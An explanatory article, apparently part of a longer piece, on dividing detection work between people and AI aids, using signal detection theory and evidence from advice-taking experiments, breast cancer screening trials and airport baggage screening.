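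The tree found more signals in every dataset, but it correctly cleared more harmless cases in only half of them. In the other half, it may partly have been laxer rather than better at telling signals from harmless cases. It also needed a tiebreaker in 20 to 49% of cases. (The paper's main results put the lower end at 22%, but its supplementary figures show 20% for expert endoscopists.)

The gain came from how each arrangement settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who had initially disagreed with it adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers who didn't know its answer sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided against it only 47% of the time. Tiebreakers let more of the AI's errors through but did better overall because the AI was right more often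 than wrong.

In 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. Based on these averages, people with advice would settle 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, and tiebreakers would settle about 21, the same as siding with the AI every time. So on average, the second person made up for the first one's reluctance to follow the AI but added little accuracy beyond the AI's own. This won't be true of every dataset, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on news headlines to 87% on hotel reviews.

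### Telling right advice from wrong

Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as a detection task of its own, in which the thing to detect is correct advice that contradicts one's own answer. Adopting correct advice is a hit, and adopting wrong advice is a false alarm. If q is a person's chance of being right alone, a is the AI's, and H and F are these hit and false-alarm rates, the accuracy of the two arrangements is

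advice: qa + q(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − q)aH

tree: qa + q(1 − a)q + (1 − q)aq.

The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI are both right, the second those in which only the person is right, and the third those in which only the AI is right. The formulas differ only in who settles disagreements. An independent tiebreaker is right with probability q whichever side is correct, so the advised person has to do at least as well as someone judging the case afresh. If misses and false alarms are equally common, as in the running example, a person who has no bias towards or against the AI must tell right advice from wrong with a d′ as high as their own d′ for the original task.

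People don't seem to come close. The average rates of 34% and 20% correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43, with a cutoff that strongly favours keeping one's own answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people can't tell good advice from bad well enough and also take too little of it. Taking too little looks like the bigger problem here. The tiebreakers' rates imply a d′ of about 0.48, which is hardly better. They differed mainly in siding with the AI much more often. If advised people had been as willing to do so, they would have settled nearly as many disagreements correctly. Averages over such different tasks can only suggest this, though, and judging by earlier experiments, people probably won't easily become more willing.

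### When the tree beats the AI alone

Because the tree works like a majority vote, it overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. It corrects an error when the AI is wrong and both people are right, and adds one when the AI is right and both people are wrong. With independent errors, it therefore beats the AI alone only if

(1 − a)q² > a(1 − q)², or a/(1 − a) < [q/(1 − q)]².

The AI's odds of being right must be lower than the square of a person's odds. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so each person needs odds above 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, each person must be right more than about 91% of the time.

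The running example falls just short, because the person is right 69% of the time and the square of their odds is 5.0, compared with 5.3 for the aid. The tree would miss 163 signals, 4 more than the aid alone, and would need a second person in 37% of cases. For a real detection task, the designer should make the comparison separately for signals and for harmless cases, because overall accuracy barely reflects misses when signals are rare.

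People who tend to make the same mistakes need to be more accurate than this, because two people who are both wrong will outvote an AI that is right. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree on six datasets and found that it was less accurate than the AI alone in all of them. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. It is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people, but an organisation that could let a strong AI decide alone should not expect it to improve accuracy.

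The tree's advantage over AI advice also depends on who breaks ties. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 when the first person was also a high performer. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case and call on senior ones only for disagreements. But senior doctors who know that every case they receive is disputed may judge differently from the people in these datasets, who didn't know which cases were disputed.

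### Giving people only the doubtful cases

A case split can use the aid's confidence to decide who judges each case. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state the rule that gives the highest accuracy. The person gets a case if they are at least as likely to be right as the aid is with its best answer. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the designer instead compares the expected harm from the person's errors with that from the aid's.

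In the running example, the person is right 69% of the time, so the aid keeps every case on which it is more than 69% sure and hands over the rest, about one in five. Together they miss 140 signals and raise 140 false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.16. This is better than even ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no advice, and it takes a fifth of the human work. The improvement comes from using the aid's score. People tend to ignore scores shown as advice, but here the score determines who handles each case, so the improvement doesn't depend on people heeding it.

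On the doubtful cases, the person misses 31% of the signals, whereas the aid would miss 40%. The split stops helping if the person's d′ on these cases is below about 0.5, which could happen because whatever confuses the aid may also confuse the person. A designer should test people on the cases the aid would hand over, rather than on a typical mix.

Showing people the aid's score for the doubtful cases adds little. Even if the person in the example used it perfectly, misses would fall only from 140 to 137, because the score carries little information when the aid is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment. People gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy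 automated the confident cases and gave people the rest with the AI's prediction, but showing the prediction improved negligibly on selective automation alone. A radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar also favoured giving cases either to people or to AI, and rarely to people assisted by AI, unless people's mistakes in using the advice could be corrected.

### Learning when to hand over

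To apply the rule, a designer has to know how likely the person is to be right on each case. Learning-to-defer algorithms estimate this from past cases. The idea grew out of work in the 1950s on classifiers that could leave cases unclassified. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces its modern form to Madras and colleagues, who proposed in 2018 that AI hand some cases to people to make their joint decisions more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method that in theory leads to the best rule for handing cases over.

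In that method, the algorithm scores each possible answer and the option of deferring to the person. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer and, if the person got the case right, the score for deferring too. In use, the algorithm defers whenever that option scores highest. It can therefore learn which kinds of case the person handles well, but it needs records of the person's unaided answers and the correct answers for many cases.

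Most of these algorithms assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays, in which the false-alarm rate was 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. Their own algorithm also uses whether the person was right on recent cases, so it can send them fewer cases when they start making mistakes. It outperformed the standard method on hate speech, chest X-rays and pictures of objects, but the tests used simulated people, whose accuracy varied in patterns that the researchers chose or copied from real annotators.

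Real workplaces would find it hard to supply the feedback this method needs. An airport may never learn that a bag it let through held a weapon, and a missed cancer may take months or years to show. The researchers tested their method with late, wrong and missing feedback, but an organisation that rarely learns whether its decisions were correct would have to rely on planted test cases.

A simpler way is to assign each kind of target to the detector with the higher d′ for it. For example, software might search bags for explosives while the screener searches for guns and knives. But nobody knows beforehand what a bag holds, so both must examine every bag, and their false alarms add up. If the software wrongly stops 9% of harmless bags and the screener 5%, together they stop nearly 14%. This division also fails if a target is assigned to neither detector, or if each detector's designers or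 managers think the other detector covers it.

### An aid that is confidently wrong

In the split by confidence, 80 of the 140 misses are signals that the aid wrongly cleared and no person checked. That is acceptable if the aid's confidence matches its accuracy. But an aid can be confident and wrong about a whole class of cases, for instance when an attacker uses an explosive that was not in its training data.

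Suppose a new kind of target looks harmless to the aid but is as visible to people as any other. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 such targets each arrangement would find. The other columns cover ordinary cases, and the human workload figures assume that signals are rare.

| Arrangement | Misses per 1,000 signals | False alarms per 1,000 harmless cases | Joint d′ | Human judgements per 1,000 cases | New targets found per 1,000 |
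|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 159 | 159 | 2.00 | 0 | 159 |
| Person alone | 309 | 309 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 691 |
| Advice, ideal use | 152 | 152 | 2.06 | 1,000 | 258 |
| Advice, half the ideal shift | 177 | 177 | 1.86 | 1,000 | 455 |
| Person reviews alarms (both must report) | 418 | 49 | 1.86 | 159 | 110 |
| Person reviews cleared cases (either may report) | 49 | 418 | 1.86 | 841 | 740 |
| Tiebreaker | 163 | 163 | 1.97 | 1,369 | 546 |
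| Split by the aid's confidence | 140 | 140 | 2.16 | 195 | 215 |

(The rows for reviewing alarms and cleared cases assume that the person keeps their usual cutoff.)

The split has the highest joint d′ on ordinary cases but finds only about a fifth of the new targets. Ideal use of advice finds only slightly more, because a person who rightly trusts the aid on ordinary cases will also trust it on new targets. Someone who gives the aid too little weight misses 25 more of every 1,000 ordinary signals but finds far more of the new targets. The "either" rule finds the most, though partly because it stops so many cases of every kind.

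The value of this protection depends on how likely new targets are, so it is greater against terrorists, who may adapt to evade software, than against tumours, which don't. An organisation that chooses a split can get some protection by sending people a random sample of the cases that the aid classifies with high confidence. A 5% sample would catch few new targets directly, but it could reveal within weeks that the aid was missing them, if they were common enough to appear in the sample. For very rare targets, testers would have to make examples and insert them among the cases.

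### The proposal to separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this kind of division for radiology in a 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. They argued that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes ignore it when it is right, and that separate responsibilities might give more reliable results. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarizes their three models:

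- AI first: the AI handles the start of the work, such as gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

Only case allocation clearly divides the detection task. If the AI just fetches records or writes up findings, the radiologist does all the detecting and doesn't have to weigh an AI's judgement of the image. But RSNA's example of the AI-first model is a trauma centre that uses AI to review chest X-rays overnight. If radiologists see those results before they read the images, the centre is using the AI for advice.

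Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol preferred case allocation. They described three versions, in which the AI rules out normal cases, assigns readers according to risk, or allocates cases by complexity. They also wanted hospitals to test the models in pilot programmes and publish the results. Breast screening programmes have since tested some divisions of this kind on patients. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which may benefit if AI takes over whole cases.

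The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a more specific rule that Rajpurkar later proposed. AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. He based this on a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on one measure of discrimination, yet its help didn't improve their average accuracy. Advice worked best when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. But under the proposed rule, the AI would already have taken the cases it was confident about, so doctors would see only the uncertain advice that made them worse.

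*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, takes the opposite side from the editorial, though it doesn't respond to it directly. It argues that medicine should build AI teammates and keep clinicians' judgement at the centre of difficult decisions. It cites a system of several AI agents that did worse when researchers combined the best agent for each subtask. This is a reason to test whole systems, whether people and AI work as a team or in separate roles. Another study it cites supports separate roles. Skilled clinicians in that study became much less accurate with AI support because they gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed.

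In practice the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Beyond autonomy* accepts that AI may work alone on low-risk, high-volume tasks. Its example is ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and has a hit rate of 99.9% for abnormal ones. It clears only 36% of normal X-rays and leaves all other X-rays to people. Rajpurkar and Topol's first version of case allocation divides the work in the same way.

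*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a study of prostate scans that provides better evidence for teamwork. When 61 readers assessed 360 scans with AI advice, their hit rate rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their false-alarm rate fell from 53.3% to 49.9%. So advice can help specialists distinguish positive scans from negative ones. But these figures compare readers with and without advice, while the case for separation rests on comparing advised readers with the AI alone.

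### Improving the advice

Where a person must make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it, a designer can still change what that person sees. Explanations of an AI's answer are meant to help people notice when the reason behind it is bad. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of explained advice, using over 50,000 further decisions. Some versions highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, and others showed similar examples or marked features on a picture of a skin lesion. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the comparisons and about equal in two. For dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, explained advice was no better than plain advice.

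The three comparisons that the tree lost all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51% of the time without help. In one of them, people who saw the AI's answer and its 87% accuracy rate beat the tree by 6 points. They only had to believe that the AI was much better at the task than they were, without understanding its reasoning. Across all the datasets, the researchers found no consistent sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

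Explanations also fail to protect people from a bad aid. The radiology review describes a randomized experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. One reason may be that many explanations are poor. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly drove an AI's answer, often miss the disease on chest X-rays.

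Another option is to show advice only where it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) defines the value of showing information as how much it is expected to reduce the person's losses, and proves that the best policy is to show it whenever that value passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how often the organisation can show the information. On benchmark data, this policy beat both always showing the information and never showing it. In two studies with real users, it could also beat letting people choose for themselves, but the advantage depended on the task. To estimate the value of showing advice, a designer would need records of how people decide with and without it.

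Timing is easier to change. An aid can give its answer before the person looks or after they have recorded their own. Waiting makes it harder for the person to copy the aid without thinking, but people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Delayed advice therefore seems to suit a weak aid, where the main danger is following it too closely, better than a strong one that people already overrule too often. The effect may be small, since timing made little difference in the simulated baggage experiments. Recording the person's answer first also gives the organisation an unaided judgement for every case, so it can keep measuring the person's d′ and, once the truth is known, check whether a fixed rule would have decided better than the person did after seeing the advice.

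## Breast screening: divisions tested on patients

Breast screening programmes divided detection between two people long before AI could take part. Researchers can therefore compare an arrangement that includes an aid with one that already works well, on tens of thousands of women. They have tried AI as one of the readers, as a sorter that sets how many people read each case, and as the only reader of cases it classifies with high confidence.

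### Two readers and a meeting

At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays without knowing each other's answer. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets an all-clear letter. If either does, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for more images and possibly a biopsy.

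In the first stage, a flag from either reader sends a case to the second stage, a meeting where people can dismiss false alarms. In a trial at this hospital, the two radiologists flagged 7.4% of women, the meeting recalled 2.9%, and 0.45% turned out to have cancer. Unlike an independent tiebreaker, the members of the meeting know what the first readers thought.

Screening programmes differ in whether the second radiologist knows the first one's assessment. In southern Sweden the second reader sees it, while in Britain the second reader may or may not know it, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. The gain from a second reader is modest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers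 per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes have a strong reason to ask whether a machine could do the second reading.

### AI in place of one radiologist

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this in Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the X-rays of 55,581 women without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to the meeting, where members could see the AI's score and its outlines of suspicious areas. Because all three had read every examination, the researchers could work out which examinations would have reached the meeting with fewer readers. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the trial.

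| First readers | Women flagged | Recalled after the meeting | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With AI in place of the second radiologist, the programme found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. This change would save one reading per woman and add about 1,560 meetings per 100,000 women.

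Adding the AI was more useful than adding another radiologist. Adding the AI to two radiologists led to 87 more recalls and 19 more cancers detected, about one for every five additional women recalled. Adding a radiologist to the AI led to 695 more recalls and 15 more cancers detected, about one for every 46.

The "AI only" row looks even better, since it has nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and about half the recalls. Nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed, so d′ requires a guess. Suppose the two radiologists found 74% of the cancers, as radiologists did in another Swedish trial. The d′ after the meeting would then be about 2.6 for two radiologists, 2.7 for one radiologist and AI, and 2.9 for AI only. (AI only would lose its lead over the mixed pair if the two radiologists had found more than about 88%.)

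But the AI's results in that row also depend on the meeting, where people rejected 73% of its flags. Without the meeting, the AI would have recalled 5.7% of women instead of 1.5%, and on the same guess its d′ would have been about 2.2. The true figure is higher if people at the meeting dismissed some cancers that the AI had rightly flagged, but they would have had to dismiss nearly 60 to explain the whole difference. So people who review a good aid's alarms can improve on it a great deal, though participants in the laboratory seldom did.

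The people at the meeting had two advantages over those participants. They could consult the woman's medical history, and they knew whether two colleagues had also seen something. If a hospital actually replaced both first readers with AI, the people at the meeting would have to sort 3,162 flags without the second advantage. The 861 recalls and 246 cancers in the table are therefore not a reliable guide to the results the hospital would get.

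### Flags that only the AI raised

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues looked more closely at what the meeting did with each kind of flag, using data from 54,991 of the women. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all flagged examinations that led to a cancer diagnosis, whether or not the meeting recalled the woman.

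| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Recalls that were cancer | Flags that led to a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3% |

The meeting recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet their recalls were more than six times as likely to reveal cancer. It also trusted two radiologists more than one radiologist and the AI, although the pairing with the AI was right ten times as often. In signal detection terms, the members seem to have required more evidence for a recall when the suspicion came from the AI. They also seem to have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag,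 since cases without one made up 46% of the recalls but 8% of the cancers. It may still be right to recall these women, because one in 35 had cancer and a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary visit.

Some of the extra cancers were less urgent because they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the AI-only recalls and 3% of the one-radiologist recalls found invasive cancer, a fourfold gap that is smaller than the one for all cancers.

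None of this proves that the meeting missed cancers. Whether its standard was too strict depends on the doubtful cases just below the cutoff, and the average accuracy of the recalls is weak evidence about those. The AI may have flagged a few fairly clear cancers and a great many harmless marks that two people could quickly dismiss. A meeting that applied the same standard to every flag would then recall few of the AI's flags, and those recalls would usually be right. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a similar caution from the researchers, who say that the AI may flag images whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist.

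About 1,800 women were flagged only by the AI and then cleared by the meeting. They did not have biopsies, so only cancers that appear later can show whether the meeting was wrong to clear them. Among 1,800 women with an ordinary all-clear, about three would be expected to develop a cancer before the next screening. Follow-up would have to find clearly more than three to suggest that the meeting dismissed correct flags.

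A Scottish study suggests that readers had good reason for many of the dismissals. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), AI rechecked examinations after the normal reading and flagged 1,345 for another look. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women, or 4%, and found 11 more cancers. The 4% recall rate and the 20% of recalls that were cancer are both close to the Swedish figures for AI-only flags, but at this centre about the same share of ordinary recalls were cancer. The readers dismissed over half of the flags after comparing the images with the woman's earlier ones, and a spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

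*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people do discard real cancers. It describes a simulation with Google's AI as the second reader, using old examinations from 50,000 women in England whose later health was known. Twenty-two human readers settled 8,732 disputed cases in their usual way. They removed many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found at or before the next screening. These lost opportunities limited the benefit of using the AI, but the arrangement was still no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%. Google employed some of the researchers.

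### AI that decides how many people look

At least one radiologist read every examination in the MASAI trial, which took place at four screening sites in southern Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations receiving each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

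Lång and colleagues report that the AI also advised the radiologists by marking suspicious spots on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. The radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. This may reduce the danger that Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004, when readers with an aid missed cancers it had not marked. However, the radiologists could see the score from the start, and had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously harmless.

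That instruction addresses the tendency to give a good aid too little weight, because it specifies what radiologists should do after the strongest alarms instead of leaving them to judge how far to lower their cutoff. Since the programme recalled about 2.2% of women, the instruction could have affected almost half of the recalls.

The sorting works because cancers are concentrated at the top of the scale. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that the same version of the AI scored 87% of the cancers detected at screening at 10. At MASAI's detection rate, about 56 in 1,000 examinations with a score of 10 would contain a detected cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest, so a second reader has little to find among the rest.

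Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The data on reading workload come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women.

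| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings, including meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

(Medical papers usually report specificity, the share of harmless cases that the programme clears, which was 98.5% in both groups.)

The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%. The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority.

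Chance would not easily explain the rise in the hit rate, and a laxer cutoff can't explain it, because the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The joint d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. The benefit to the women is less clear. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the group with AI, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them could lead to needless treatment. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel judged that most of the gain was probably real, because the additional cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

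### What the radiologists contributed in MASAI

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI. The AI didn't decide alone in either group, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists made the AI's results better or worse.

The Norwegian data are weak evidence that the radiologists did add something. A newer version of the AI had an area under the curve of 0.928 there, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1 if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. That is well below the 3.0 in MASAI. But Norwegian radiologists had decided which women to recall, so a cancer that only the AI could detect counted as a cancer only if it appeared later. This makes the AI look worse than it is and the radiologists look better than they are.

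It is also unclear which part of the MASAI procedure helped, because the trial changed the number of readers and introduced scores, marks and an instruction about recalls. Some evidence suggests that advice alone does little. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American practice where one radiologist reads each examination. After the practice introduced a version of the same AI, neither recalls nor cancer detection changed significantly. The study compared 24,520 women with 21,630 from earlier years. At five or six cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have only somewhat over 100 cancers, so the study could have missed a moderate gain.

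German researchers studied advice given after a radiologist has judged an examination. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the software prompted radiologists to reconsider when they had cleared an examination that it rated as highly suspicious. It did so for 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted the suggestion for 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. The prompts probably prevented many misses, though the second radiologist or a later reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway.

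### Leaving the confident cases to AI

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues went further in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), with a design that resembles the case allocation Rajpurkar and Topol preferred for radiology. The AI recalls or clears a woman by itself if its confidence is high enough, and two radiologists read the remaining cases as usual. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers applied this rule to 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018, which included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers.

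The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that estimate was. One measure was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious spot. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 100%, so estimates near either extreme count as confident.

*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* (2025) reports that radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations, with recall and detection close to those of ordinary double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows one cancer that the radiologists found and the AI would have missed with the entropy measure. The AI was weaker than a single radiologist over all examinations, but it discriminated almost as well as double reading on those where it was confident. This supports the argument for a case split, since an aid can take over some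 of the work without being the better detector overall.

The rule has not yet been used to make decisions about patients' care. The researchers took the radiologists' answers from old records, made when radiologists were reading all the examinations. If AI removed the easy ones, radiologists would see a higher share of cancers and might change their cutoffs. The remaining cases would probably take longer too, so a 38% cut in examinations may save less than 38% of the reading time. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* quotes the researchers' call for a prospective trial to measure this. Verboom told RSNA that a programme might one day send some women home without a radiologist seeing their images, but "We're not there yet".

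### AI with no radiologist at all

An aid that does well on selected cases may do badly if it has to decide all of them. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared a commercial AI with radiologists on more than 30,000 past examinations. The AI sorted women into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the radiologists had recalled 7.2% of women screened with standard digital X-rays. The AI would have recalled 14% if only elevated risk led to a recall, and 41.8% if intermediate risk did too.

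The AI was almost always right when it cleared a woman, but that is a weak test when cancer is so rare. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a programme that cleared everyone would be right 99.5% of the time.

The high recall figures may reflect a lax cutoff more than poor discrimination. AI did well by itself in a British study with a different cutoff. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 examinations. The AI had a hit rate of 54.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 43.7% and 4.8% for the first reader. That gives a d′ of about 1.7 for the AI and 1.5 for the person. (The hit rates are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which would have been hard or impossible to see.)

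So this AI was better at detecting cancer than one radiologist, but a programme that let it recall women directly at that cutoff would have to accept many more false alarms than a consensus meeting allows. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that pairing it with a human reader also created more disagreements for a third expert to settle. When the researchers ran the AI in the background at 12 working sites, they found that its scores had shifted and they had to reset the cutoff.

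### Putting the designs into practice

Many Swedish regions are introducing AI-supported reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026). HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes EDITH, a British trial that will compare several AI tools at 30 sites. A review of 13 publications, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), found almost no change in detection on average. Recalls fell by 11% in the designs where AI sorts cases. Where AI was an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a fall of 20% to a rise of 90%. The review's table wrongly lists ScreenTrustCAD as having no consensus stage. This error matters because the consensus meeting kept recalls down in that trial.

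A designer who replaces one reader with AI therefore has to plan the meeting as carefully as the reading. Hiding who raised a flag would stop members from favouring their colleagues, but it would also hide useful evidence, since flags from all three readers were far more likely to mean cancer than flags from one. It seems better to tell members how often each combination of readers has been right. The programme should also record the AI-only flags that the meeting dismisses and check them against later cancer diagnoses.

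Sorting is supported by the strongest trial and is the easiest of the three to reverse, because a person still sees every image. Its weak point is the single reader of low-scoring cases, who may find less than one cancer in 1,000 examinations and knows that the AI has scored these cases as low risk. A programme can test this reader by inserting old images of cancers that the AI scored low and checking whether the reader still finds them.

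Splitting the work by the AI's confidence depends on that confidence being justified on local equipment, which the Dutch results can't establish for another hospital. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* quotes Verboom as saying that her study's main point was the value of measuring uncertainty, and that the split it tested wasn't necessarily the best one. Before adopting the rule, a hospital could run it in the background while radiologists read everything, and count the cancers among the examinations the AI would have cleared.

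The same background run would supply the comparison that MASAI lacks. If the AI scores every examination before anyone reads it, the programme can pick the cutoff at which the AI would recall as many women as the radiologists do, wait two years, and compare the cancers each would have caught. The comparison will be somewhat biased against the AI, because women whom only the AI would have recalled don't get a biopsy. If the AI still catches more cancers, the radiologists are probably making the screening results worse.

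## Airport baggage: from advising the screener to deciding for them

Airports are closer than breast screening programmes to letting software clear cases without human review. In most countries, an alarm from an explosives detector already means a cabin bag must be searched, whatever the screener thinks. In 2026, two systems for detecting prohibited items such as guns and knives passed European tests, and one manufacturer is selling its system as a way for screeners to view only the bags that trigger an alarm.

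### Who may clear an alarm

Security researchers call the process on-screen alarm resolution when the screener is allowed to clear an alarm, and an automated decision when every bag that sets off an alarm goes to a second screener for a search. Under an automated decision, someone still has to look at the X-ray images because the machine may miss a gun, a knife or a bomb.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) explains why some countries let screeners clear alarms. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 20% would otherwise send one harmless bag in five to a search, which is impractical. The newsletter cites computer simulations suggesting that a checkpoint can test about 5% of bags for traces without extra staff.

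*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both procedures with unaided screening in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The targets included complete bombs, which have a battery, a trigger and a detonator that trained screeners can recognize, and bare explosives, which often look like harmless lumps of organic material. A terrorist could connect a bare explosive to the other parts after the checkpoint.

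Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without the aid, and it improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year on the job, the aid substantially improved detection of both. The automated decision led to better detection than on-screen resolution or no aid. It also produced slightly more false alarms, but the researchers thought airports could accept the increase.

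The number of extra searches depends on the machine and is not always small. The published averages from Huegli and colleagues' experiment with electronic devices allow a rough estimate, if we assume that every image with a red frame had led to a search and that screeners had judged the other images as they did in the experiment.

| Devices shown in | Rule for alarms | Bombs found | Harmless images leading to a search | Joint d′ |
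|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trays | Screener may clear them | 54% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Trays | All go to a search | 85% | 17% | 2.0 |
| Packed bags | Screener may clear them | 39% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Packed bags | All go to a search | 80% | 12% | 2.0 |

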